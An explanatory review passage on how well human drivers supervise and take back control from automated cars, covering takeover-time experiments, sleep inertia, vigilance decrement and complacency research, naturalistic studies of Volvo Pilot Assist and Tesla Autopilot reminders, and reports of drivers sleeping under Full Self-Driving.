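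This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every request in the experiment came seven seconds before the obstacle, so a driver had six seconds left only by taking over within one second. Those drivers may have done well mainly because they were quick or the situation was easy, not because they had extra time. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the time budget. Beating a fixed budget of seven seconds is also weak support for the rule, because most people wanted longer, and a fixed budget of eight or nine seconds might have done nearly as well. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. It gives 9.35 seconds to someone who needs 3 seconds to take over, but only 8.8 to someone who needs 3.5.

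Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no participant experienced an adaptive time budget. They also limit the idea to situations the car can detect in advance. When another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the car has no spare seconds and must immediately issue the takeover request or take evasive action.

### Hands, eyes and mind

Experimenters have tried dozens of non-driving tasks. In *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, Shi and Bengler (2022) sorted such tasks by what they demand of the driver in Level 3 cars. They reported each delay in taking back control as Cohen's d, which is the delay divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

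| Comparison | Average effect on takeover time (d) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Active task against merely monitoring | 0.66 | 12 |
| Hands occupied against hands free | 0.63 | 11 |
| Visual against non-visual task | 0.33 | 9 |
| Mental demands unlike those of driving against demands more like them | 0.10 | 22 |

By this measure, occupied hands delay a driver most, followed by occupied eyes and then an occupied mind. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, supports part of this order. It found that tasks that occupied the eyes, mind and hands delayed drivers more than tasks that occupied only the eyes and mind.

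Drivers with occupied hands take longer to take over mostly because they first have to put something down or turn around. Jarosch and colleagues describe a study on real roads in which participants thought the car was driving itself, but a hidden human was driving. People who were rummaging in a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds on average to take over, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for those who hadn't turned around. People reading a printed magazine they were holding took 5.0 seconds, and people playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5.

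Having their hands full delays drivers more when they need to steer than when they need to brake. In a simulator experiment, people with their hands in a bag of toy shapes responded about 0.7 seconds later than others when they had to change lanes, but no later when they only had to stop. The delay is also shorter in urgent situations, since people drop things faster when they see a crash ahead. Zhang and colleagues still advise against letting drivers use handheld devices wherever urgent takeovers are possible, and suggest a mounted or head-up display instead.

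A blocked view harms the quality of a takeover more than its speed. In the road study, Tetris players first looked at the road two seconds later than people listening to an audiobook, but they touched the wheel and switched off the automation no later. They evidently caught up by moving their hands while still working out what was happening. In another experiment that Jarosch and colleagues review, people who had been watching a video or reading the news took over as fast as people with no task, but then kept to their lane less well.

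Mental absorption has the least consistent effect. A game of twenty questions changed where drivers looked but not how fast or how well they took over. In one experiment, people on a phone call braked sooner than people with nothing to do. In another, harder puzzles slowed drivers slightly. In Delft, drivers playing the harder memory games came closer to the obstacle and were less satisfied with their performance, but they braked and steered no more sharply. Jarosch and colleagues suggest that a demanding task can make it harder for drivers to understand the traffic but can also keep them alert, and the two effects may cancel out.

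Drivers also take over less well when they want to finish what they are doing. When researchers paid participants for each completed text message and issued the takeover request just before the end of a message, drivers carried on with about 70% of the messages, took over with one hand on the wheel, and kept their lane less well. If the task runs on a built-in screen, the car can prevent some of this by blanking the screen at the moment of the request, which makes drivers react faster.

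Having too little to do can slow a fallback user's response. Jarosch compared a quiz with a monotonous monitoring task. After 25 minutes the choice of task made no difference, but after 50 minutes the bored drivers first braked at 2.33 seconds and the quiz players at 1.71. Four of the bored drivers and two of the quiz players hit the obstacle, too few to establish a difference in crashes. Boredom can also lead to sleep. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had slept as usual drifted off involuntarily more often when supervising a self-driving car than when driving.

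### Waking a sleeping driver

A driver who has been asleep is less ready to take over than one who has been reading, because waking up is followed by a groggy period called sleep inertia. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues studied this in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), with 24 people who had agreed to sleep no more than four hours the night before. On three evenings they lay in a reclined simulator seat and had an automated drive of 20, 40 or 60 minutes in which to sleep. The seat then rose, an alarm sounded and a voice told them that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. They took over on a straight rural road with no traffic by pressing a button on the steering wheel, then drove into a town.

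Scalp electrodes recorded how deeply each person was sleeping just before the alarm. The length of the nap made little difference. People who woke from the lightest stage of sleep took significantly longer to press the button than people who were already awake. After deeper sleep, the increase in takeover time was not statistically significant, but those drivers made more mistakes once they were driving. With so few participants, the takeover times are weak evidence that deep sleep causes no delay. The mistakes matter more, because a designer who looked only at takeover times might have concluded that people were safer waking from deep sleep than from light sleep.

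The recordings suggest that this was because participants still had the slow brain waves typical of sleep after waking from deeper sleep, although their hearts were beating faster than usual. Tomzig and colleagues think the rapid heartbeat was a stress response to having to act at once. They recommend either not waking drivers from deeper sleep or giving their brains enough time to recover before they drive.

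People who have been asleep may need much longer to recover than any takeover request allows. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer resumed work less than a minute after waking. Seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed, which investigators attributed mainly to sleep inertia.

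The participants were short of sleep, so rested people might recover sooner after a nap. But the participants knew an alarm was coming and faced no hazard when it sounded, so a tired driver who wakes to a blocked lane could easily do worse.

### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. The few direct comparisons don't settle how large the difference is. Jarosch and colleagues cite one study in which drivers responded to critical situations about as fast on a test track as in a simulator, and another in which drivers responded to non-critical situations significantly faster in real traffic than in a simulator.

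Manufacturers' records also suggest faster responses on the road. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies, company means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the published experiments. But these were probably test drivers who were watching for trouble, which may explain their speed more than being on a real road does. The drivers who read magazines on real roads took 5 seconds, which is a better guide to how quickly the owner of a Level 3 car would respond in an unhurried takeover.

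Drivers in laboratory experiments probably take back control faster than they would in everyday driving, because they expect to be asked. Participants in Delft received nine requests, each within a minute of handing over to the car. In the meta-analysis, 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, and people tend to respond one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. An owner might drive for weeks without a request, so the first trial of an experiment is a better guide to everyday driving than later ones.

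Some laboratory practices, however, can make people slower to take over than they would be on the road. Most experimenters assign the non-driving task, whereas real drivers choose their own and can put it aside when the road looks difficult. Jarosch and colleagues report a comparison in which people took over in 2.4 seconds from a task they had chosen and in 3 seconds when the same kind of task was compulsory.

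Many samples are young, especially in the simpler simulators, where university researchers recruit students. This may matter less than expected, because Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time in six studies that compared age groups directly. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests but may take over sooner out of caution. However, researchers have hardly tested people over 80, and drivers who take over equally quickly do not necessarily drive equally well afterwards.

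Takeover time ends at the first steering or braking input, so a driver counts as having taken over even if they are turning towards a lorry they haven't seen. The readers who drifted in their lane and the deep sleepers who made mistakes all had fairly good takeover times.

Failures that come without a request to take over are the least tested case. Of the 36 simulator papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed, 29 always included a request, six never did and one tried both. In the larger collection, only 34 of the 520 mean times came from conditions without a request. These were slightly shorter on average, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but experimenters usually omit the request when they have told people to watch the road, so the two averages are hard to compare. In comparisons within the same experiment, people responded 0.58 seconds sooner with a request. The averages also leave out anyone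 who never reacted, so they don't show how many drivers would miss a failure that came without a request.

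## Experiments on how well people keep watching

Since the Second World War, psychologists have been measuring how often people miss a rare signal that comes without warning.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. Mackworth simulated the job in a laboratory. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps and had to report when, on rare occasions, it jumped two steps at once.

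*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more gradually after that. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in most of the research since then, with a steep early fall followed by a plateau or a slower decline.

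Most of the vigilance decrement happens in the first half-hour, so a two-hour limit on watches would do little about it. The share of failures a watcher notices therefore depends on how long they have been watching, although the earlier calculation held it constant at 80%.

### Boredom, exhaustion or caution

Psychologists have two main explanations for the decline. In underload theories, watching is so dull that people become less alert and their minds drift. In overload theories, watching for something rare is hard mental work that uses up attention faster than it recovers. The remedy would be to give watchers more to do if underload is the cause, and less if overload is.

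It is also possible that people see the signals as well as ever but become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory tests this by counting false alarms as well as hits:

sensitivity (*d′*) = *z*(share of signals reported) − *z*(share of non-signals reported)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a watcher at first reports 90% of signals and 5% of non-signals, which gives a sensitivity of 2.93. Half an hour later, they report 80% of signals and 2% of non-signals, which gives 2.90. They now miss twice as many signals because they want to be surer before they respond, while their ability to tell signals from non-signals has hardly changed.

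Many experiments have found this pattern, perhaps because people learn during the watch how rare the signals are. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that sensitivity itself falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events. Hemmerich and colleagues cite two recent studies in which greater caution and momentary lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline, but lower sensitivity did not. Caution should be easier to treat than exhaustion, because watchers have reason to respond more readily if they expect more signals or fear a miss more than a false alarm.

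### Complacency about automation

Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do. Most overseers have other work as well, and the machine they are watching usually copes without them.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. In some conditions, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either high or low throughout, while in others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

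After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine whose performance was constant detected substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose performance varied. The researchers called this complacency. People seem to stop checking a system when its performance stops changing. High reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because the constant conditions included a routine that was always poor.

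When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The failures were evidently visible, so people who also had other work had probably shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. Doing so is reasonable unless the routine misses something important. Hiring professionals may not solve the problem either, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

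### Watching the road from an automated car

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the vigilance decrement also affects people supervising a car. Participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, watching for hazards on the road. They detected far fewer hazards as the drive went on and reacted more slowly to those they detected. They also found the job demanding and stressful, which fits overload better than boredom as an explanation for the decline.

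Rice University's *Warning* (2019) summarises a follow-up by the same team with 60 drivers, most of them students. The simulated car drove itself through fog at 60 mph, passing a vehicle stopped at a junction every two or four seconds. About 1 in 19 of these vehicles stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they spotted one. Drivers detected at most about 88% of these hazards in the first ten minutes. By the last ten minutes, detection had fallen by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the condition. The only statistically clear drop came between the first and second ten-minute periods.

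Drivers detected fewer hazards when vehicles appeared more often or on an unpredictable side of the road, as overload theories predict. Those theories also predict a faster decline in the harder conditions, but the differences in rate were not statistically significant. Drivers in the harder conditions didn't rate their workload higher, so people may not realise when the job has become too much for them.

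The percentages would be different on a real road. Each vehicle in the follow-up was visible for only a third of a second, whereas a real obstacle often stays in view for several seconds and is easier to detect. But these drivers met a hazard about once a minute, while the owner of a good Level 2 car may go weeks without one, and people are worse at detecting rare signals.

The decline itself seems to occur in other conditions too. In a later simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, drivers became worse over time at telling hazards from harmless vehicles when the car was partially automated, but not when they drove manually. In tests of production cars, drivers' performance on a detection task also fell more under partial automation than during manual driving.

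### Looking without acting

In the test-track study mentioned earlier, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle they could see (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). The drivers were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each sat at the wheel while the car followed another at 70 km/h, steering itself and keeping its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The obstacle had also been briefly visible in a bend 11 seconds earlier.

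In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road, and the car braked for an obstacle by itself. Every driver looked away for more than two seconds at some point, 11 looked away for more than eight, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had clearer instructions and got a reminder if they looked away for too long. Sixty of them also had training with videos, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. For all 76, the car no longer braked for the obstacle.

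| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Written manual, reminders to look | 16 | 5 |
| Training, reminders to look | 30 | 7 |
| Training, reminders to look and to hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

Ten to 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders spent 93% of the time looking at the road, compared with 76% without them. But 28% of the drivers who got reminders still crashed, and neither the training nor the hands-on requirement made a detectable difference.

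The groups were small, and even with all 76 drivers combined, the true crash rate in such a test could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. The study also does not show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because every driver whose car would not brake received reminders.

Many of the drivers who crashed realised too late that the car wouldn't act. They rated their trust in it at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. Of the 21 who crashed, 11 said they had not seen the obstacle before the car in front swerved, or were unsure whether they had, although video showed that their eyes had been pointing towards it in the bend.

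The artificial setting may have raised the crash rate. Test leaders sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some participants said that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous. But *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also found a gap between looking and acting. Drivers using partial automation braked or steered significantly later than manual drivers, although there was no consistent difference in when the two groups first looked at the hazard.

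Gaze is still somewhat useful as a measure of attention. Among the trained drivers on the test track, 38% of those who crashed looked away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Looking away is therefore a warning sign, but having eyes on the road is weak evidence that a driver has noticed a problem or intends to deal with it.

Hand position can be misleading in the same way. Only 7 of the 21 drivers who crashed had their hands on the wheel beforehand, all of them in the group required to keep them there, so a monitor that checked both hands and eyes would have caught many of the others. In the group of 16, who could put their hands where they liked, all 11 who avoided the bag had taken hold of the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who hit it had. Holding the wheel was a sign that drivers meant to act only when they had reached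 for it by choice, not because of a reminder.

### Keeping a watcher alert

Detection doesn't always decline over a watch. Laboratory watches are unusually dull, and livelier ones sometimes produce no decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. But complexity doesn't always help. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, they got worse from the first signal onward.

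Practice can also keep detection from declining during a watch. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they recognised the signal automatically, and their performance then held steady. This probably works best when the signal always looks the same, which is rarely true of automation failures.

Rest is a more general remedy. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial detection rate. A control room can rotate its staff this way, but a driver travelling alone can take a break from supervising only by stopping the car or driving it by hand.

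A small extra task may also help people keep watching. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, showed 117 people, recruited mainly for course credit, a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car. An oncoming vehicle passed every two seconds, and the viewer had to press a key if it crossed the centre line, as 68 of the 1,350 vehicles did. One group had no other task. During the drive, a second answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

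Across all three groups, the share of hazards that people missed rose from 1.3% in the first quarter of the drive to 6.2% in the last. People who answered the general-knowledge questions missed 2.0% over the whole drive, while the other two groups each missed 5.5%. But the questions did not stop reactions from slowing. The average response time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds, with no significant difference between the groups.

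Both sets of questions should have reduced the decline if boredom were its only cause, and worsened it if overload were. Mishler and Chen conclude that both contribute. The road questions may have made people more alert but also drawn their eyes away from the hazards, since the answers were on the right-hand side of the road and the hazards came from the opposite lane.

It took only eight easy questions in 45 minutes to produce this effect. But the researchers never asked a question at the same moment as a hazard, so the experiment could not measure the harm from a badly timed interruption. The result is also a poor argument for letting drivers use their phones, because the helpful tasks in the earlier research that Mishler and Chen review were mostly brief and occasional, such as a short voice exchange every 15 minutes for truck drivers. Continuous tasks that loaded people's memory made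 the vigilance decrement worse.

### Inserted test signals

Some employers test attention by adding false signals to the work. Researchers have found a vigilance decrement in airport baggage screening, among other jobs, according to *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*. At many airports, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. When the screener presses a button to report the threat, the software displays a message that it was artificial. It also displays a message if the screener misses the threat. Managers can use the results to calculate each screener's detection rate.

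Laboratory findings on signal frequency partly support this method. People are more likely to detect a signal, and respond faster, when signals are more frequent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* adds that people who train with frequent signals still do better later, when signals become rare. Suppose a screener checks 1,000 bags in a shift and might never see a real bomb in their career. Putting a test image in every fiftieth bag would give the screener 20 threats to find per shift, which should counteract the growing reluctance to flag bags that comes from never finding anything.

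The complacency experiment gives another reason to expect inserted failures to help. People checked the automatic routine more effectively when its performance varied, and inserted failures would make even a very reliable system's performance appear to vary. However, this is an inference from a flight simulation, and the test images inserted in baggage screening check the screener rather than an automatic detector.

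A single test is unlikely to be enough. Halfway through the drive, the 16 test-track drivers with the written manual faced a different failure, when their car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may have recovered in the meantime, or that experience of one kind of failure does not prepare people for another. Test signals may therefore need to be frequent and to resemble the failures that matter.

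A screener who reports a test image has looked at the picture, recognised the threat and acted on it. That is much stronger evidence of attention than gaze, but only for threats like those in the software's library, so a screener who detects every familiar gun might still miss a type of bomb the library doesn't include.

Measuring someone's detection rate also takes many tests. A screener who finds 90 of 100 test images could plausibly have a true rate of anywhere from 83% to 94%. Running 100 tests takes five shifts for a screener who sees 20 test images a shift, but almost two years for a driver tested once a week. Testing drivers is also more dangerous, because a false obstacle could make them brake in traffic, whereas a screener can stop the conveyor belt.

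### Timed presence checks

Ships use a simpler test of attention. The International Maritime Organization, the UN body that sets shipping rules, requires most merchant ships to carry a bridge alarm that the officer on watch must keep resetting, at a set interval of between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't reset it in time, a light flashes on the bridge, and 15 seconds later an alarm sounds there. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the captain or a backup officer can hear it. The reset buttons must be where the officer has a proper view out.

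The interval limits how long an incapacitated officer can go undiscovered. At the 12-minute setting, an officer who falls asleep just after a reset could leave the ship unwatched for 12 and a half minutes before the alarm reaches anyone else. A ship at 15 knots would cover about three nautical miles in that time, and less than one at the 3-minute setting. Such gaps may be tolerable in open sea, but a car at 120 km/h covers 6 kilometres in three minutes, so presence checks in a car must be far more frequent.

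Pressing the button proves that somebody is awake, in roughly the right place and able to respond, but not that they have looked outside. An officer could reset the alarm while filling in the log, and may start to do so out of habit.

The reminders to hold the wheel on the test track were also presence checks. They came whenever a driver's hands had been off the wheel for more than five seconds. Of the nine drivers in that group who crashed, seven were holding the wheel beforehand. More frequent checks would have detected a sleeping driver sooner, but they would not have helped drivers who were awake realize that the car was going to hit the obstacle.

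A more demanding check would ask for something that only someone watching could know, such as the position of the nearest ship. Mishler and Chen's experiment used questions of this kind about the road. The answers could show whether someone had read a speed-limit sign, but people who were asked the questions were no better at spotting a car on the wrong side of the road than people who were not.

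## What drivers do when partial automation is on

Participants in experiments know they are being tested, and most use the automation for an hour or less. To find out what people do over weeks, researchers fit ordinary cars with cameras and let people drive them to work. The *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes one such project, in which cameras film the driver's face and body. Wang and Zhou (2026) report in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that it covers 122 participants and 511,000 miles.

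The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT have studied two Level 2 systems together, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. When the researchers made their recordings, both systems used sensors in the steering wheel to check that the driver was holding it.

### A month with Pilot Assist

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people from the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks as if it were their own. Analysts coded 139 hours of motorway driving second by second, noting when the driver was handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for something, and when both hands were off the wheel.

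Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after the first, which kept the automatic steering on more continuously, and group C after the second, which made the hands-on warnings more insistent. The table shows the share of time each group spent on distracting activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
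|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but after two weeks they were less careful with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The types of distraction also differed among the three groups. In group A, texting and other phone handling rose from 1.3% to 6.3% of the time under Pilot Assist. Group B's increase in distraction came entirely from activities such as eating and grooming.

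The evidence for a change over time is weak because groups A and B hardly used the system. In the last two weeks, group A drove with Pilot Assist for one hour in total and group B for 36 minutes. Group C used it for 26 hours over the month, so its figures are more reliable, but the researchers had recruited that group for heavier motorway driving and had trained it with more emphasis on the system's benefits. They could not tell whether the software, the training or the people made the difference.

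Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first, in which case the automation changes when people eat but not how much. Group B's figures fit this explanation, since its members were distracted for about 12% of their motorway time in the first two weeks and 11% in the last two, across all driving modes. Eating while the car steers may also be safer than eating while steering, so a higher rate of distraction under automation does not by itself show that driving became more dangerous.

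IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which carries a later correction for errors in the video coding, reports that the ten drivers later labeled group A were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month. This large relative increase started from a low base. In Reagan and colleagues' analysis, the share of time these drivers had both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. Group B drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel.

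*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, found that they looked down and at the centre screen more as soon as they switched on Autopilot, and that hands-free driving rose by 32%. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed glances around 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off. While it was on, 22% of the glances down or to the centre screen lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not make up for this by looking at the road for longer in between.

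Not every study finds such a change. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* cites an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues in which drivers' attention differed little between manual and partially automated driving.

### Where the two-second figure comes from

Researchers often count glances of more than two seconds because of the 100-Car Study, which filmed ordinary drivers in the United States. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) compared the moments before crashes and near-crashes in that study with samples of uneventful driving. When drivers looked away from the road ahead for more than two seconds in total, their risk of a crash or near-crash was at least double that of normal driving. Brief glances to check the surroundings lowered the risk.

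The two seconds are a total over about six seconds, so three glances of 0.8 seconds would exceed them. But people often treat them as a limit on a single glance, which also has some support. In a later comparison of 24 ways of combining glance measures, which the National Academies cite, the length of a single glance predicted crashes best.

The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) repeated the test on rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a later study. It examined the five seconds before the trouble began and the one second after. The odds of a crash or near-crash were 2.1 times as high when the driver looked away for more than two of those six seconds as when the driver never looked away. The true ratio could plausibly be between 1.2 and 3.6.

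When drivers looked away mattered more than their total time looking away. Drivers who looked away throughout the second before and the second after the trouble began had 9.3 times the odds of a crash, compared with drivers who watched the road for those two seconds. Looking away three to five seconds beforehand did not significantly raise the odds. The risk comes from glances that coincide with something going wrong, and longer glances are more likely to do so. The National Academies' best model of risk therefore combines the timing of glances, their average length and the driver's uncertainty about the situation, rather than using a single threshold.

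In these recordings, the trouble nearly always began when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. That situation is a poor guide to the risk under partial automation, because a Level 2 car normally slows down by itself when the car ahead does. A two-second glance away at that moment should be much less dangerous for its driver than for someone driving by hand.

The remaining danger comes from events the car does not handle, such as the rubbish bag on the test track. Nobody has shown that two seconds is the right limit on glances away from the road for those events. An obstacle visible from far away leaves time for a longer glance, while a sudden steering fault may leave less than two seconds. Drivers who look back at the road also have to work out whether the car is about to act, which someone driving by hand never has to do.

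Where drivers look also changes. Morando and colleagues found that drivers using Autopilot made fewer driving-related glances, such as those to the mirrors. Klauer and colleagues associated glances of this kind with lower risk. Drivers could therefore spend the same total time looking away from the road ahead while their glances became less useful.

Correction time matters on real roads too. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The clips show the road but not the driver, so it is unclear from them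 whether inattentive drivers let the gap shrink further.

### What drivers learn from reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) measured how drivers adapt to repeated reminders to pay attention. It recorded 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

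Autopilot reminded the driver when it sensed too little force on the steering wheel. At first the reminder was silent, with a small icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did not respond, a tone sounded, usually after about 15 seconds. Further tones followed, and finally the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. At 120 km/h, a driver absorbed in a phone could travel half a kilometre in those 15 seconds before hearing anything.

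Drivers soon learned to stop the reminders before they became unpleasant. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated ones fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

After Autopilot's silent reminders to hold the wheel, drivers had their hands on it more but did not look at the road more. The share of time with no hands on the wheel fell from 48% before a reminder to 35% afterwards. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a reminder and 74% afterwards. During the reminder, the figure fell to 56% because they were looking at the screen where it appeared.

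Even that effect wore off. By the fourth week, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Around silent reminders, they spent 9 percentage points more of their time on non-driving tasks than in the first week, and also 9 points more looking away from both the road and the screen.

Shorter, more frequent lapses could still be an improvement, because by the earlier formula an overseer who splits the same total time looking away into shorter glances misses fewer failures. But these drivers also looked away for more of the time around reminders, and the researchers did not analyse whole trips, so the study does not show whether the drivers became safer overall. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) adds that short lapses may become so frequent that the attention between them is worth little.

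The study had no group without reminders, so it is hard to separate the effect of the reminders from the effect of drivers growing used to the car. The car's sensor was also crude. In about half of the silent reminders that analysts could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Drivers who are already doing what the car asks have some reason to treat a warning as a nuisance.

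Lockouts varied most from driver to driver. Ten of the 14 drivers had none, and the other four had 16 between them, including one driver who had 12. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, which suggests that they deter people, though the drop mostly reflects one persistent driver learning to avoid them. This kind of penalty places little burden on attentive drivers and affects the few who most need it.

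Reminders triggered when drivers look away from the road should improve attention more than reminders triggered when they take their hands off the wheel. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, drivers who got reminders when they looked away spent more time watching the road. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* cites a study without reminders in which some glances away lasted up to 40 seconds.

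Tesla has since made this change, and TechSpot reports that its cars now use an interior camera to judge whether the driver is watching the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety file for European regulators, reports that only 2.5% of 513 million automated lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. Tesla takes this as a sign of high attentiveness. However, 2.5% is almost 13 million lane changes, and the percentage depends on how readily the system issues warnings. Some owners also defeat the monitoring, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a driver was watching.

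### Drivers asleep under Full Self-Driving

Reminders most need to catch drivers who are falling asleep. Klauer and colleagues found that drowsy drivers had four to six times the crash and near-crash risk of alert ones in ordinary driving. A re-analysis with a different comparison sample, *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data*, put the odds ratio at 38.7. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates are higher than those for looking away for two seconds.

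Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary on 9 September 2026 in response to the 43 videos that NBC News collected. According to the congressman's office in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), 17 of the videos had appeared that year. Krishnamoorthi asked what Tesla had told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, about how often its drivers disengage. He also asked whether the agency had tested the cabin camera with its view blocked, and what findings would lead to a recall. He asked for answers by 30 September.

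The letter also objected to a message that Tesla cars had reportedly begun to display, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". The message suggests Full Self-Driving to people when they are least able to supervise it. NHTSA raised the same concern with Tesla, noting that its manuals require an attentive driver. The message makes more sense if the driver would otherwise keep driving by hand, since a drowsy person may leave the road within seconds of nodding off. But stopping to rest is safer than either, and a driver who feels protected may be less inclined to stop.

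The 43 videos may not all show sleep, since the congressman's office says only that the people in them appear to be asleep. InsideEVs reports that when viewers of a viral clip thought a woman was asleep, she replied that her eyes were open. It can also be hard to tell which system a car was running. Carscoops could not establish whether a Model X in another clip was using Full Self-Driving or the simpler Autopilot.

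A larger problem is that nobody knows what share of sleeping drivers end up in a video. The 43 videos imply 4,300 cases if people film and post one in 100, and 4.3 million if they post one in 100,000. The 17 videos from 2026 don't establish a rising trend either, since there may have been more cars with the software or more people looking out for sleeping drivers. The videos also offer no comparison with people who fall asleep while driving by hand, whose sleep rarely lasts long enough to film.

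Surveys suggest that sleeping is uncommon. Owners surveyed in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* said that sleeping, texting and watching videos were among the things they did least often. But people may not admit to such behaviour, and careful owners may be more willing to respond.

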